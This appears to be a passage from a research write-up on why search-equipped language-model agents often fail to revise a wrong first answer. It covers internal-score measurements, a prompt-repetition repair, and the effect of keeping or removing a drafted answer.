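When Qwen3 8B correctly changed its answer, the page raised the new club's score by an average of 9.46 and lowered the old club's by 7.39, so the new club gained 16.85 on the old one. When the model kept the old club, the page raised the new club's score by 3.42 and lowered the old club's by 2.41, a gain of only 5.83. These averages cover the later layers, where the two groups of cases differed most clearly.

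The page therefore had some effect even when the model kept its old answer. In Gemma's failures, the page raised the new club's score without reliably lowering the old club's. These measurements don't prove what caused the failures, because the researchers did not alter the model's internal states to see whether the answer changed.

The same researchers also tested a repair that keeps the question close to the evidence. They re-ran 157 failed checks in which the model had to find one outdated line in a list of facts. This time, the program repeated the full prompt, including the list, after each page the model opened. The model then passed 41 of the checks (26.1%). Because the re-run included only earlier failures, some of these might have passed on a second attempt even without the repeated prompt.

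Getting an agent to open more opposing evidence may not correct its error. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) tested agents on short artificial documents and found that opening counter-evidence more often did not necessarily improve accuracy. The order of the first evidence also affected final answers more when agents searched for themselves than when they received all the evidence at once. The two conditions differed in several ways, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of searching.

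#### Systems that draft first

Failure to revise an answer matters most for systems that produce one before they search, such as FLARE and the judge that Badshah and colleagues tested.

If the program leaves that first answer in the conversation, it recreates the condition in which Nemotron lost 16.1 points. The draft can then affect the answer even after a successful search, and a wrong draft can also affect the search itself. When Pagadala and colleagues' agents searched for themselves, a wrong suggestion raised the share of answers that repeated it from 3% to 21% for Nemotron and from 2% to 10% for Qwen3.5. None of the 21 Nemotron attempts that repeated the suggestion had retrieved a page with the answer.

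The simplest repair is to use the draft for the query and then remove it before the model answers. In Pagadala and colleagues' control condition, Nemotron did 16.1 points better when it read the same passages without its confident wrong answer, which shows how much this could help. If the draft has to remain, presenting it as a guess should do less harm. With complete evidence, Nemotron repeated a hedged suggestion in 7.5% of responses, compared with 27.5% for a confident one.

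A model may still suspect an answer from memory after its draft is removed. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) describes agents that used one or two searches to confirm such an answer on BrowseComp, an older set of difficult web questions. These short searches largely disappeared on newer questions that the agents could not answer from memory. A test of whether an agent can correct itself should therefore include questions whose answers the agent misremembers, and check whether it searches for evidence against its first answer.
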